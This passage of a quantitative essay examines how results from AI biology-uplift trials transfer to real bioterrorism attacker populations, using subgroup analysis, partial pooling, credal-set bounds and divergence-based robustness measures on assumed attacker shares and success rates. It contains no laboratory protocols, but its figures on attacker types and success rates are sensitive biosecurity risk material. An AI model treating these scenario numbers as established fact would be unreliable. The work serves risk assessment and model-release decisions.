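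Hong and colleagues tested for factors that change the gain from AI in cell culture alone, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. There is some reason to expect a different pattern in other tasks. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions from the models for cell culture, but for molecular cloning the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Someone trained enough to notice these mistakes might gain a lot from AI in cloning, even if training made no difference to the gain in cell culture.

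The results are hard to extend to trained biologists because the volunteers' biology experience varied so little. The standard deviation was a little under 5 points on the 30-point scale, so a trained biologist with a score of 28 would be about five standard deviations above the average volunteer. Extending the trial's trend that far means raising the factor for one standard deviation, which has an interval of 0.34 to 1.36, to the fifth power. The odds ratio for a trained biologist could then be anywhere from roughly 0.005 to 4.7 times the average volunteer's, and even this range assumes that the trend continues unchanged.

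The volunteers also reasoned better than the general population, averaging about 115 on a test where the norm is 100. Only 127 took it, because Hong and colleagues gave it at the end of the study, after some people had left.

None of this weakens the trial's main result, which is about novices. The essay published by METR states that the trial directly tests only whether novices can use AI to do laboratory work, and that studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to design. However, the subgroup tests cannot support a claim about all attackers. They provide some evidence against very large differences among inexperienced volunteers, but almost none about how much AI would help trained biologists.

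A larger trial could estimate more precisely how a characteristic such as experience changes the benefit from AI, but it would be expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Recruiting a wider range of people would be more efficient, because precision also depends on how much the volunteers differ in the characteristic. Doubling the spread of experience improves precision as much as recruiting four times as many people. A trial with equal numbers of novices and trained biologists would therefore estimate the effect of experience on that benefit much more precisely than a trial of the same size with only novices.

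### Trials with other participants

The narrow range of participants in any one trial is hard to make up for by comparing separate trials, because the trials also differ in many other ways.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people from two backgrounds did different tasks. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions. Another 47, with STEM backgrounds and programming experience, did coding and other long computer-based tasks. If one group had gained more from AI than the other, the difference could have been due to either their backgrounds or their tasks, and the trial could not have shown which.

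The tasks clearly mattered. Among the STEM volunteers, AI access raised the average score on one coding task from 17% to 78%. On another coding task both arms scored zero, and on the longest task the AI arm scored slightly lower, at 53% compared with 58%. Uplift therefore ranged from about −5 to 61 points among people recruited in the same way. (The longest task was unusual because participants in both arms received the key scientific paper.)

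On a virology test in the study, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts never had AI, so their uplift is unknown, and the scores don't show that novices gain more. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half.

On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, the experts scored 32.5%, and novices with AI scored 25%. An expert who copied that model's answers would have gained about 17 points, and one who also corrected some of its mistakes would have gained more, but nobody tested whether experts would do either.

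*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot study of ten volunteers from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had experience of laboratory biology. All ten attempted a three-day task, five with only the internet and five with ChatGPT o1 as well. On the first attempt, one of the five without AI succeeded, compared with three of the five with it. Within two attempts, three had succeeded without AI and four with it. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for two people without AI and three with it.

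The 40-point uplift on the first attempt among national laboratory employees is only weak evidence that they make better use of AI than the students in the Active Site trial, where the uplift for cell culture was 14 points. If AI made no difference, a gap of at least 40 points in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The task and the AI model also differed between the trials, and staff helped participants who got stuck.

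The pilot's report recommends observing in detail how people use AI rather than building such studies around statistical tests, because people vary too much in aptitude, disposition and motivation. That is sensible with ten participants, and it can reveal why AI helps some people more than others. But the transport formula requires the uplift for each attacker type, which observation alone does not supply. The report also recommends recording as many personal characteristics as ethics rules allow. This is more useful for estimating uplift by attacker type, since it would let analysts combine the results of several small studies.

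An older study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), did give AI to both experts and students. It tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students with some biology training. Participants answered questions about planning a biological threat, and assessors scored the answers out of 10. AI access raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. By these figures, experts gained about three and a half times as much as students in accuracy and twice as much in completeness.

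However, the overall effects were not statistically significant, and the difference between experts and students is even harder to measure. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points and each of the four groups had 25 people, the standard error of the difference in gains would be 0.8 points, more than the observed difference of 0.63 for accuracy. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a better score for a written plan doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of carrying it out.

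The evidence does not settle who gains more. OpenAI's estimates are somewhat higher for experts, while the Active Site estimates are somewhat higher for less experienced people, although all of those participants were novices. Both differences could be noise, or both could be real, because AI can help in two ways. It can supply knowledge that a person lacks, which helps novices most, especially on written tests where they can copy the answer. It can also add to knowledge that a person already has. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, which novices may be unable to do. Task difficulty also matters. If experts already succeed 95% of the time, they can gain at most 5 percentage points, but on a task that most experts fail, they may be the only people close enough to success for AI to make the difference.

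### Why the largest subgroup estimate misleads

The highest and lowest subgroup estimates of uplift in a trial exaggerate the true range, because the group with the highest estimate is usually there partly by luck. An analyst without good evidence about who gains most might nonetheless use them as the best and worst cases.

Suppose the researchers divided the Active Site volunteers into four equal groups by a characteristic that doesn't affect uplift, such as season of birth. Each group would have about 19 people in each arm, and the standard error of its cell culture uplift would be about 16 points. If the true uplift is 14 points in every group, the highest of the four estimates will be about 30 points on average, and the lowest about −2. The researchers would wrongly conclude that uplift depends heavily on who the attackers are. With ten groups, the expected extremes are about 52 and −24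 points. Dividing attackers into more types therefore widens the apparent range of uplift even if all types respond identically.

Testing for significance first does not solve the problem. In the earlier calculation with two halves, a difference had to reach about 31 points to be significant. If the true difference were 20 points, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least one and a half times the true difference.

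Partial pooling is a better approach. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall uplift, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier:

**pooled estimate = w × (the group's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (overall uplift), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)**

Here s is the standard error of the group's estimate and σ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across groups. If the true uplifts differ a lot, σ is large, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change. If the observed differences are mostly noise, w is close to 0 and every group's estimate ends up near the overall uplift.

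The data give some indication of σ, because the variance of the groups' estimates is on average σ² + s². For example, four invented estimates of 40, 19, 9 and −12 points, each with a standard error of 15.6, have an average of 14 and a variance of about 467. Sampling error accounts for 15.6², or about 243, which leaves 224 for real differences, so σ is about 15 points and w is 0.48. The pooled estimates are roughly 26, 16, 12 and 2 points, which reduces the gap between the highest and lowest from 52 points to 25.

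These pooled figures are better estimates for each group, but the gap between them tends to be smaller than the true gap, because pooling shrinks real differences along with the noise. To estimate the range of uplift across groups, an analyst should simulate many sets of true uplifts consistent with the data and calculate the range in each set. Four groups are also too few to determine σ well. Estimates as spread out as these would occur about 12% of the time if σ were zero, so the estimated range depends partly on what the analyst assumed about σ beforehand.

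Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across tasks, but not across subgroups. On the core sequence, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. Their model, which also draws on the other tasks, estimates a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), changing the apparent effect of AI from a small harm to a small benefit. With only nine successes, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI has a broadly similar effect on different tasks.

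The same kind of assumption matters even more for attacker types that no trial included. Partial pooling will produce an estimate for biology PhDs even from a trial that included none. Without data on PhDs, that estimate is the overall uplift, and σ measures how far off it might be. But this σ describes how much the novices in the trial differed from one another, so it would be reliable for PhDs only if they differ from novices no more than novices differ among themselves.

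## The range of uplift across possible attacker distributions

There is little trial evidence on how uplift varies between attacker types, so an analyst has to assume some of the values. Righetti's scenario provides a complete set. If we hold each type's uplift fixed at his figures, we can see how much the overall estimate depends on the attacker shares alone, and what an analyst can still conclude without knowing those shares.

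### One scenario, three attacker populations

The table starts from Righetti's central values for the scenario in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning. All figures calculated from them in this section are arithmetic on his assumed rates, not trial findings.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
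| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per year | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of attackers | 1.7% | 22.7% | 75.6% |
| Laboratory success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Absolute uplift | 20 points | 10 points | 0.9 points |
| Relative uplift | 2 | 11 | 10 |

The transport formula gives an uplift of 0.017 × 20 + 0.227 × 10 + 0.756 × 0.9, or about 3.3 percentage points. This raises the average attacker's chance of success from 0.64% to 3.93%, or 6.1 times the original chance.

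The attempt rates are the weakest inputs, so two alternatives are worth testing. In one, PhDs are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. In the other, they attempt attacks ten times as often as in the table, at 3 per million, which is the top of Righetti's 90% range.

| Attempt rates | PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
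|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all types | 0.07% | 9.1% | 90.8% | 0.20% | 1.94% | 1.7 points | 9.9 |
| Righetti's central values | 1.7% | 22.7% | 75.6% | 0.64% | 3.93% | 3.3 points | 6.1 |
| PhD rate ten times higher | 14.8% | 19.7% | 65.6% | 3.21% | 8.72% | 5.5 points | 2.7 |

Absolute uplift more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while relative uplift falls by almost three quarters. The worst case is therefore the bottom row for absolute uplift and the top row for relative uplift.

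### Why the two scales rank attackers in opposite orders

PhDs gain the most percentage points in this scenario and have the smallest ratio. Each PhD added to the attacker population therefore raises the average gain in points. The overall ratio, as in the invented trial, gives extra weight to types that succeed more often unaided. If bₖ is the success rate of type k without AI and Rₖ is its relative uplift, then

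**relative uplift = Σₖ wₖRₖ, where wₖ = qₖbₖ / (q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + …)**

The weight wₖ is type k's share of the successes that would happen without AI. With the central values, PhDs are 1.7% of attackers but account for 53% of unaided successes, so their ratio of 2 greatly lowers the average. If they attempt ten times as often, they account for 92% of unaided successes, and the overall ratio is not far above 2.

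Ratios also depend on more of the attackers' characteristics than differences do. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, show that applying a difference to a new population requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the effect, whereas applying a ratio generally requires adjusting for every characteristic that predicts the outcome. A ratio therefore generally requires adjusting for more characteristics whose frequency among attackers is unknown.

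The reversal occurs partly because success rates can't exceed 100%. Attackers who often succeed without AI may gain many percentage points, but they can't multiply their success rate by much. PhDs, who succeed 20% of the time without AI, can improve at most fivefold, and applying the bachelors' elevenfold gain to them would give a success rate of 220%. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) warns that assuming an equal ratio or an equal difference across populations can lead to such impossible probabilities.

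Relative uplift is very sensitive to the success rate without AI when that rate is small. Righetti's 90% range for everyone else's success rate without AI is 0.005% to 0.2%. If 1% of them succeed with AI, their relative uplift could be from 5 to 200, while their absolute uplift stays between 0.8 and 1 percentage point. With equal attempt rates, using his detailed figure of 0.05% instead of his summary figure of 0.1% raises the overall ratio from 9.9 to 12.9, but raises the absolute uplift by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

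Suppose one developer restricts a model when it raises attackers' success rate by 5 percentage points, and another does so when it multiplies that rate by five. Given the same evidence and beliefs about attackers, the two can reach different decisions. With the central values, only the second developer restricts the model, but if PhDs attempt attacks ten times as often, only the first does. The first developer's rule is better for estimating harm because the number of additional successes depends on absolute uplift.

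The opposite rankings depend on these particular numbers. If AI raised the PhDs' success rate only from 20% to 22%, PhDs would have both a smaller percentage-point gain and a smaller ratio than bachelors, and adding PhDs to the attacker population would usually lower both measures.

### Limits instead of a single distribution

Experts who cannot agree that PhDs make up 1.7% of attackers might still agree that the share is between 1% and 15%. Suppose they also put STEM bachelors between 10% and 40%, with everyone else making up the rest. These limits are illustrative, although 15% is close to the PhD share that results from the top of Righetti's range for PhDs' attempt rate. The analyst then reports the lowest and highest uplift across all distributions within these limits.

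In imprecise probability theory, a closed and convex set of distributions like this is called a credal set. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the lower and upper expectations of a quantity as its smallest and largest averages under the distributions in such a set. Here the quantity is the uplift of each attacker type, and the two expectations are the ends of the range.

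Finding them is easy because absolute uplift is linear in the shares. If a is the share of PhDs and b the share of bachelors, both written as fractions, then

**absolute uplift = 0.9 + 19.1a + 9.1b points.**

Moving 1% of attackers from the "everyone else" group to the PhD group adds 0.19 points of uplift, whatever the starting mix, and moving them to the bachelor's group adds 0.09. Because these gains are constant, an analyst can find the highest uplift by raising one share until it reaches a limit, then doing the same with the other. The highest and lowest values are therefore at two of the set's four corners, where the shares have reached their limits.

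| PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 89% | **2.0 points** (lowest) | 6.1 |
| 1% | 40% | 59% | 4.7 points | **8.2** (highest) |
| 15% | 10% | 75% | 4.7 points | **2.5** (lowest) |
| 15% | 40% | 45% | **7.4 points** (highest) | 3.1 |

Absolute uplift ranges from 2.0 to 7.4 points, and relative uplift from 2.5- to 8.2-fold. Relative uplift is not linear in the shares, but its extremes are also at corners. This is because the ratio exceeds a given number c exactly when the success rate with AI, minus c times the rate without it, is positive, and that expression is linear in the shares. Absolute and relative uplift reach their extremes at different corners, so an analyst who calculated the ratios only for the populations with the lowest and highest absolute uplift would report a range of 3.1- to 6.1-fold, which is much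 too narrow.

The opposite mistake is to apply the limits on each attacker type's share separately. Adding up the smallest contribution each type could make gives 1.6 points, and adding up the largest gives 7.8, but the shares behind each total do not sum to 100%. Molinari calls this kind of range an outer region, meaning that it contains every value consistent with the assumptions and some that are not. An outer region can still be good enough if, for example, the decision depends only on whether uplift exceeds 1 point, since the whole range is above that.

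The same shortcut is much worse for ratios. Among the admissible populations, success without AI ranges from 0.39% to 3.4%, and success with AI from 2.4% to 10.9%. Dividing the extremes gives a range of 0.7- to 28-fold, and the low end would mean that AI makes attackers less successful, even though it helps all three types. The error comes from dividing one population's success rate with AI by a different population's rate without it.

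Linearity also makes it easy to see how much each limit affects the range. Lowering the ceiling on PhDs from 15% to 5% would reduce the top of the range from 7.4 to 5.5 points, while lowering the ceiling on bachelors by the same ten percentage points would reduce it only to 6.5. In linear programming, the general method for problems like this, the change in the optimum per unit change in a limit is called the limit's shadow price. Each percentage point of uncertainty about PhDs widens the range about twice as much as one about bachelors. But the bachelors' limits are about twice as far apart, so the two groups contribute almost equally to the width of the range.

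The corners may be populations that no expert believes in. An expert might accept that PhDs could be 15% of attackers and that bachelors could be 40%, but think it very unlikely that both are true. The analyst can ask about the combination and add the answer as a further limit, for example that the two types together make up at most 45% of attackers. That limit alone would reduce the maximum uplift to about 6.5 points, with 15% PhDs and 30% bachelors. Another option is to average over the elicited shares, but this requires a probability for every mix.

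The limits could also be much wider than in this example. If each type's attempt rate can be anywhere in Righetti's 90% range for it, independently of the other two, the uplift ranges from 0.9 to 9.9 points. The lower limit is almost the same as the uplift for everyone else alone. All three rates are unlikely to be at the extremes that produce these limits at the same time, so this range is wider than a 90% range for the uplift itself. Still, an analyst using it could say little about whether the uplift exceeds a 5-point threshold.

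### When experts will only rank the types

Some experts may refuse to give limits but be willing to say which types are more common. Suppose they say that everyone else makes the most attempts, bachelors come next, and PhDs make the fewest. This ranking also defines a set with corners, which are the populations that only just satisfy it:

- everyone else makes all the attempts (0.9 points);
- everyone else and bachelors make half each (about 5.5 points);
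- all three types make a third each (10.3 points).

Given the ranking, uplift ranges from 0.9 to 10.3 points. With no assumption about the attacker distribution, it would range from 0.9 to 20 points, so the ranking narrows the range by about half.

A ranking of attempt rates works differently, because it concerns how likely one person of each type is to try. Righetti suggests that this rate rises with training, since PhDs have a better chance of success and are more likely to know that such an attack is an option. If he is right and his headcounts are roughly correct, absolute uplift is at least 1.7 points and relative uplift is at most 9.9-fold, the figures for equal attempt rates. A higher attempt rate among the better trained would shift the mix towards them, which would raise absolute uplift, because they gain more points, and lower relative uplift.

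The assumption is uncertain. Righetti also cites evidence that terrorists tend to be younger and less wealthy than other people, which could mean that highly trained professionals are less likely to attempt an attack.

Together, the two rankings give a range of 1.7 to 10.3 points. The upper end still requires PhDs to make a third of all attempts, so each would have to be about 1,300 times as likely to try as a person in the largest group. In Righetti's central estimates, this ratio is 30. If experts agreed that it is at most 100, the range would narrow to between 1.7 and 6.0 points, or 3.0- to 9.9-fold. Once the headcounts are known, a cap on the ratio of attempt rates is a linear constraint on the shares, so an analyst can add it directly without estimating how many attacks people attempt each year.

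### More types, and types nobody has tested

With three types, a person can find the corners by hand, but the number of corners grows quickly as types are added. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) gives an example that amounts to 20 categories with no share above 10%, which has 184,756 corners.

There is no need to list them. If the only limits are a minimum and a maximum for each type, the analyst gives every type its minimum share and hands out the rest in order of uplift, filling the type with the largest uplift to its maximum before moving to the next. Reversing the order gives the lowest value. For rankings, caps on ratios and other linear limits, a computer can solve the general problem:

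**maximise or minimise Σₖ qₖτₖ, subject to Σₖ qₖ = 1, qₖ ≥ 0 and the stated linear limits.**

This calculation would be quick even for Zhang's 12,500 attacker profiles, but it needs an uplift τₖ for each profile, and trials have measured hardly any.

The method also works for a list of candidate distributions. Suppose three experts each insist on a different one of the three populations at the start of this section. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) notes that adding every mixture of the listed distributions leaves the bounds unchanged. So the uplift stays between 1.7 and 5.5 points, whatever weights a decision-maker gives the three experts.

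An analyst may need less information about a characteristic measured on a continuous scale, such as years of laboratory experience, than about a set of attacker types. If each year of experience adds the same number of percentage points to uplift, uplift depends only on the attackers' average experience, so limits on that average are enough. If the relationship is linear on another scale, such as the odds ratios in the Active Site trial, groups with the same average experience can have different uplifts in percentage points, and the analyst needs the whole distribution of experience. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) makes this point about medical treatments: the average is sufficient when the model and the reported effect use the same scale.

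So far the uplift of each attacker type has stayed fixed, but two of the three values are guesses even within the scenario. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022), on choosing treatments for an unknown population, handles similar uncertainty about both responses and the mix of people. It finds the worst outcome for each kind of person, then the worst mix of people. This works when the limits on responses are separate from the limits on each kind's share of the population.

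Suppose attackers with bachelor's degrees gain 10 points, those with PhDs gain between 0 and 40, and everyone else gains between 0 and 2. Under the earlier limits on each group's share of attackers, the lowest average uplift is 1.0 point, when only the bachelor's group benefits and it makes up 10% of attackers. The highest is 10.9 points. Not knowing the exact uplift for two of the three groups nearly doubles the width of the range, from 5.4 to 9.9 points.

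### Where the estimate reaches 5 points

For the developer with a 5-point threshold, the central estimate of 3.3 is below the line and the top of the range is above it. The attackers who are not PhDs gain 3.0 points on average, if bachelors and everyone else keep their present proportions. Each PhD gains 17 points more than that, so

**absolute uplift = 3 + 17a points,**

which reaches 5 when a is about 12%. That is seven times the central share of 1.7%, and it corresponds to an attempt rate of 2.3 per million among PhDs, nearly eight times the central estimate. An eightfold error sounds large, but the rate is still inside Righetti's 90% range.

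The 12% figure also depends on the mix of the other attackers. If attackers with bachelor's degrees make up 40% of the total, a PhD share of 2.4% is enough. If they make up only 10%, even the maximum PhD share of 15% is too small.

The developer with the fivefold threshold would restrict the model only if PhDs made up less than about 3% of attackers, because relative uplift falls below fivefold above that share. This assumes the other two types keep their present proportions to each other. Between 3% and 12%, neither developer would restrict the model.

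### When AI changes who attacks

All of these ranges compare the same attackers with and without AI, but Righetti's AI scenario also doubles the attempt rates of people with bachelor's degrees and everyone else. He says AI could also increase the number of attackers by reducing the money they need, strengthening their motivation or bringing bioterrorism to more people's attention, but he does not model these effects.

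The evidence is mixed on how easily attention to a type of attack leads people to attempt it. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation. He also cites research that found no apparent increase in ISIS's or al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons after COVID-19, although individuals acting alone may behave differently.

With his doubled rates, attempts rise from 2.6 to 5.2 a year. Each group's share of attackers barely changes, because the two groups that double already made up 98% of the total. The share of PhDs falls from 1.7% to 0.9%, and average uplift falls from 3.29 to 3.15 points. A developer who tracked only the transported uplift would see a slight improvement while the number of attempts nearly doubled.

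Expected successes per year show the difference. These are successes in the laboratory, before any of the later obstacles in the model.

| Step | Expected successes per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original attackers without AI | 0.017 | |
| AI raises success within each type | 0.104 | +0.087 |
| The mix of attackers shifts | 0.096 | −0.008 |
| The number of attempts rises | 0.190 | +0.094 |

The total is about eleven times the starting value. When the changes are applied in this order, uplift within types accounts for half of the increase and the additional attempts account for slightly more than half, while the change in composition slightly reduces the total.

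The split depends on the order of the steps. If the additional attempts come first, while success is still rare, they add only 0.017 successes a year. The change in the attacker mix then subtracts 0.009, and AI's help within each attacker type adds 0.165, or 95% of the increase. Neither order is more correct, because the new attempts and the higher success rates multiply each other. Reporting each change on its own is clearer. AI help without extra attempts adds 0.087 successes a year, the change in attackers without AI help adds 0.008, and both together add 0.173, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects.

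Righetti finds the same interaction in his estimates of deaths. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of people with bachelor's degrees rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A risk estimate that uses a trial's result but leaves the attempt rate unchanged could therefore be far too low.

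For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues distinguish an increase in the chance of success ("efficacy uplift") from an increase in the number of attacks ("volume uplift"). They add "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger or better defended victims. In their nine models, no single factor drives the increase in risk. If those estimates are roughly right, a trial that measures only success rates misses much of the uplift AI gives cybercriminals.

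A larger change in composition can make the average success rate fall even when AI helps everyone. For example, under the earlier limits on shares, attackers might start at 15% PhDs and 40% bachelor's graduates, with 3.4% of attempts succeeding without AI. If a new system then attracted so many untrained people that PhDs fell to 1% and bachelor's graduates to 10%, only 2.4% of attempts would succeed with AI. But if the PhDs attempted as often as before, total attempts would have to rise fifteenfold for their share to fall that far, and expected successes would be about ten times higher.

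## How far the attacker population must differ before the conclusion changes

The limits in the previous section required experts to name attacker types and bound their shares. If nobody can defend such a list, an analyst can start from a reference population, usually the trial's volunteers, and ask how much it would have to change before the average uplift crossed a decision threshold. If even a drastic change would not alter the conclusion, uncertainty about who the attackers are matters less.

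Take an invented trial in which the volunteers fall into four equal groups:

| Group of volunteers | Share | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No science degree, no AI experience | 25% | 0 points |
| No science degree, AI experience | 25% | 5 points |
| Science degree, no AI experience | 25% | 15 points |
| Science degree, AI experience | 25% | 34 points |

The average uplift is 13.5 points. A developer who restricts models at a threshold of 5 points would restrict this one, and a developer with a threshold of 20 points would not. Either decision could be wrong if the actual mix of attackers differs from the one assumed in the average.

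Throughout, each group's uplift stays fixed and only the mix changes, so the assumption of like response still has to hold. (*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* does the reverse: that 2026 paper looks for the smallest change in outcomes among similar people that would overturn a result.)

### The worst subgroup of a given size

One way to measure how far a population differs from a study's volunteers is by how many of the volunteers it leaves out. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate the worst average effect in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the study population. They show that this equals a tail average, which is the average effect among the share α of people with the worst expected effects.

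The average uplift for any half of the volunteers in the example is between 2.5 points (the two lowest groups) and 24.5 points (the two highest). The worst case for the first developer is the low end, where restricting the model would have been unnecessary, and the worst case for the second is the high end.

This is a special case of the limits on shares described above. If pₖ is group k's share of the reference population, a subgroup that makes up a fraction α of that population can contain at most all of group k, so the group's new share is at most pₖ/α. With α at 50%, no group's share can more than double. Choosing α therefore limits every group's share, without a separate limit for each.

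The analyst can also report the α at which the conclusion changes. In the example, every subgroup containing at least 62.5% of the volunteers averages 5 points or more, and every subgroup containing at least 65% averages 20 points or less. The two developers' conclusions are about equally fragile by this measure.

Jeong and Namkoong tried the method on 2009 data on whether enrolling in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, led people to visit a doctor. The average effect among nearly 83,000 survey respondents was positive and significant, but it was no longer significant among the 80% for whom it was weakest. Over the following decade the population changed, and the average effect did lose significance. In a second example, Americans were much more likely to object to spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and that effect stayed significant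 in subgroups as small as 20% of respondents.

Choosing α in advance is harder. Jeong and Namkoong recommend a smaller value when the study population is unrepresentative, which suggests a very small one for attackers. But estimating uplift in a small subgroup requires a large trial. Active Site's trial had 153 participants, so a 5% subgroup would contain about eight people, or four in each arm. At the success rates seen in cell culture, the standard error of the subgroup's estimated uplift would be about 34 percentage points, even if the analyst knew in advance which eight people to choose.

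### The nearest population that changes the result

The second measure is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the reference mix and q another mix, the divergence of q from p is

**D(q‖p) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ).**

The measure of difference between the two attacker mixes is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. In the example, it reaches ln 4, or about 1.39, when every attacker belongs to a single group.

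Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, gives several reasons for using this measure. One is that it doesn't depend on units, so measuring income in dollars or in logarithms makes no difference. Another is that it registers any change in the mix of people, whereas a distance based on averages can miss a change that matters. For example, if equal numbers of rich and poor people replaced people with middling incomes, average income could stay the same while the average effect changed sign.

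The analyst then looks for the mix with the smallest divergence from p among all those whose average uplift is a chosen value t. This is a minimisation with two constraints, Σₖ qₖ = 1 and Σₖ qₖτₖ = t. Giving each constraint a multiplier, ν and λ, and setting the derivative with respect to qₖ to zero gives

**ln(qₖ / pₖ) + 1 + ν + λτₖ = 0.**

Solving for qₖ, and choosing ν so that the shares sum to one, gives the nearest mix, q*:

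**q*ₖ = pₖ exp(−λτₖ) / Z, where Z = Σₖ pₖ exp(−λτₖ).**

Each group's share is multiplied by a factor that depends exponentially on its uplift, and λ takes whatever value makes the average equal t. To confirm that no other mix is nearer, note that ln(q*ₖ/pₖ) equals −λτₖ − ln Z. The average of that expression is −λt − ln Z under every mix whose average uplift is t. So for any such mix q,

**D(q‖p) = D(q‖q*) + D(q*‖p).**

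The first term on the right is never negative, so D(q‖p) is smallest when q = q*, and the minimum is −λt − ln Z.

For an average uplift of 5 points, λ is about 0.079, so each additional point of uplift cuts a group's weight by 7.6%. The divergence is 0.275. For an average of 20 points, λ is negative and the divergence is 0.117.

| Uplift of group | Volunteers | 62.5% subgroup averaging 5 points | Nearest mix averaging 5 points | Nearest mix averaging 20 points |
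|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 25% | 40% | 49% | 14% |
| 5 points | 25% | 40% | 33% | 17% |
| 15 points | 25% | 20% | 15% | 24% |
| 34 points | 25% | 0% | 3% | 46% |
| Divergence from volunteers | 0 | 0.33 | 0.275 | 0.117 |

(The last column of shares adds to 101% because of rounding.)

Measured by relative entropy, the second developer's conclusion is much more fragile than the first's, although the two are almost equally fragile by the subgroup measure. A subgroup of 65% cannot raise any group's share by a factor of more than about 1.5. Relative entropy does not impose this limit, so the nearest mix can raise the 34-point group from 25% to 46%. An analyst who thinks attackers might be concentrated in one unusual group should therefore prefer relative entropy.

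Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, convert the smallest divergence into a number between 0 and 1:

**s = exp(−smallest divergence).**

The s-value is defined for an average of zero, but subtracting t from every uplift adapts it to any threshold t. A value near 1 means a slight change in the population would overturn the result, and s is 0 if no mix of the groups can reach the threshold. The s-value is 0.76 for the first developer and 0.89 for the second.

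Gupta and Rothenhäusler's rule of thumb is that values above 0.6 suggest instability, so both conclusions would be unstable. They add that a proper cut-off depends on how much the population is expected to change, and nobody knows this for attackers.

All of these figures depend on the group uplifts, which trials estimate poorly. Sampling error spreads the estimates apart, which tends to make a conclusion look more fragile than it is, but the error can also make the conclusion look more robust. Spini recommends focusing on the lower confidence limit of the smallest divergence that would change the conclusion, because overstating robustness is the more serious mistake.

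### Why the shares are more useful than the distance

In the attacker mix closest to the volunteers that averages 5 points, only 18% of attackers have a science degree, compared with half of the volunteers, and 36% have AI experience. A specialist on terrorism may well have a view on whether 18% is realistic, but has no way of judging whether attackers differ from volunteers by a divergence of 0.275. About half of the people recorded as pursuing biological agents in the database Righetti cites seem to have had a STEM degree, which is some evidence that 18% is too low.

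The divergence measures how much a population differs from the volunteers, but not in which direction. Mixes at a divergence of 0.275 from the volunteers can have an average uplift anywhere from 5 to 23.5 points. A population always preserves the conclusion if its divergence is below the smallest value that can overturn it, but one further away may preserve it too, if it differs mostly in ways that don't affect uplift.

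Comparisons with other populations help show how large this divergence is. Spini reanalysed a lottery in which Oregon offered Medicaid to uninsured adults on low incomes. The offer made out-of-pocket medical spending less common, and the smallest divergence that would eliminate this effect is 0.327. He compared that figure with how far the Oregon participants diverge from roughly eligible people in each state on race, sex, age, education and urban residence. The divergence for Virginia is 0.276, almost exactly the amount that would overturn the first developer's conclusion. Poor, uninsured adults in two American states can therefore differ by that much. The comparison is loose because divergence depends on which characteristics the analyst includes, but it would be surprising if attackers and student volunteers were more alike than that.

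Spini also describes the nearest population in which the effect disappears. In that population, 54% smoke, compared with 64% in the trial, and 28% were educated beyond high school, compared with 33%. None of the six characteristics he reports differs from the trial by more than ten percentage points. These averages can understate the change, because combinations of characteristics may shift more than any single one. An expert on attackers should therefore also see the shares of the main combinations, as in the table above.

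One can also interpret a divergence by how many people one would have to observe to notice the difference. In the invented trial, an analyst using Spini's likelihood ratio test would need a random sample of roughly 20 attackers whose groups are known to have an 80% chance of telling the nearest 5-point mix from the volunteers' mix. The database Righetti cites has only 13 cases, so past cases can make a mix look implausible but cannot reliably exclude it.

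Changing one characteristic at a time can also help. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define a version of the s-value in which only the distribution of a chosen variable may shift, while everything else stays the same among people with a given value of that variable. If only AI experience shifts in the example, the average stays between 7.5 and 19.5 points, so neither developer's conclusion can change. If only the share of degree holders shifts, the average falls to 5 points when that share is 11%, at a divergence of 0.34. An expert panel with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the share of attackers who hold degrees.

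### External robustness

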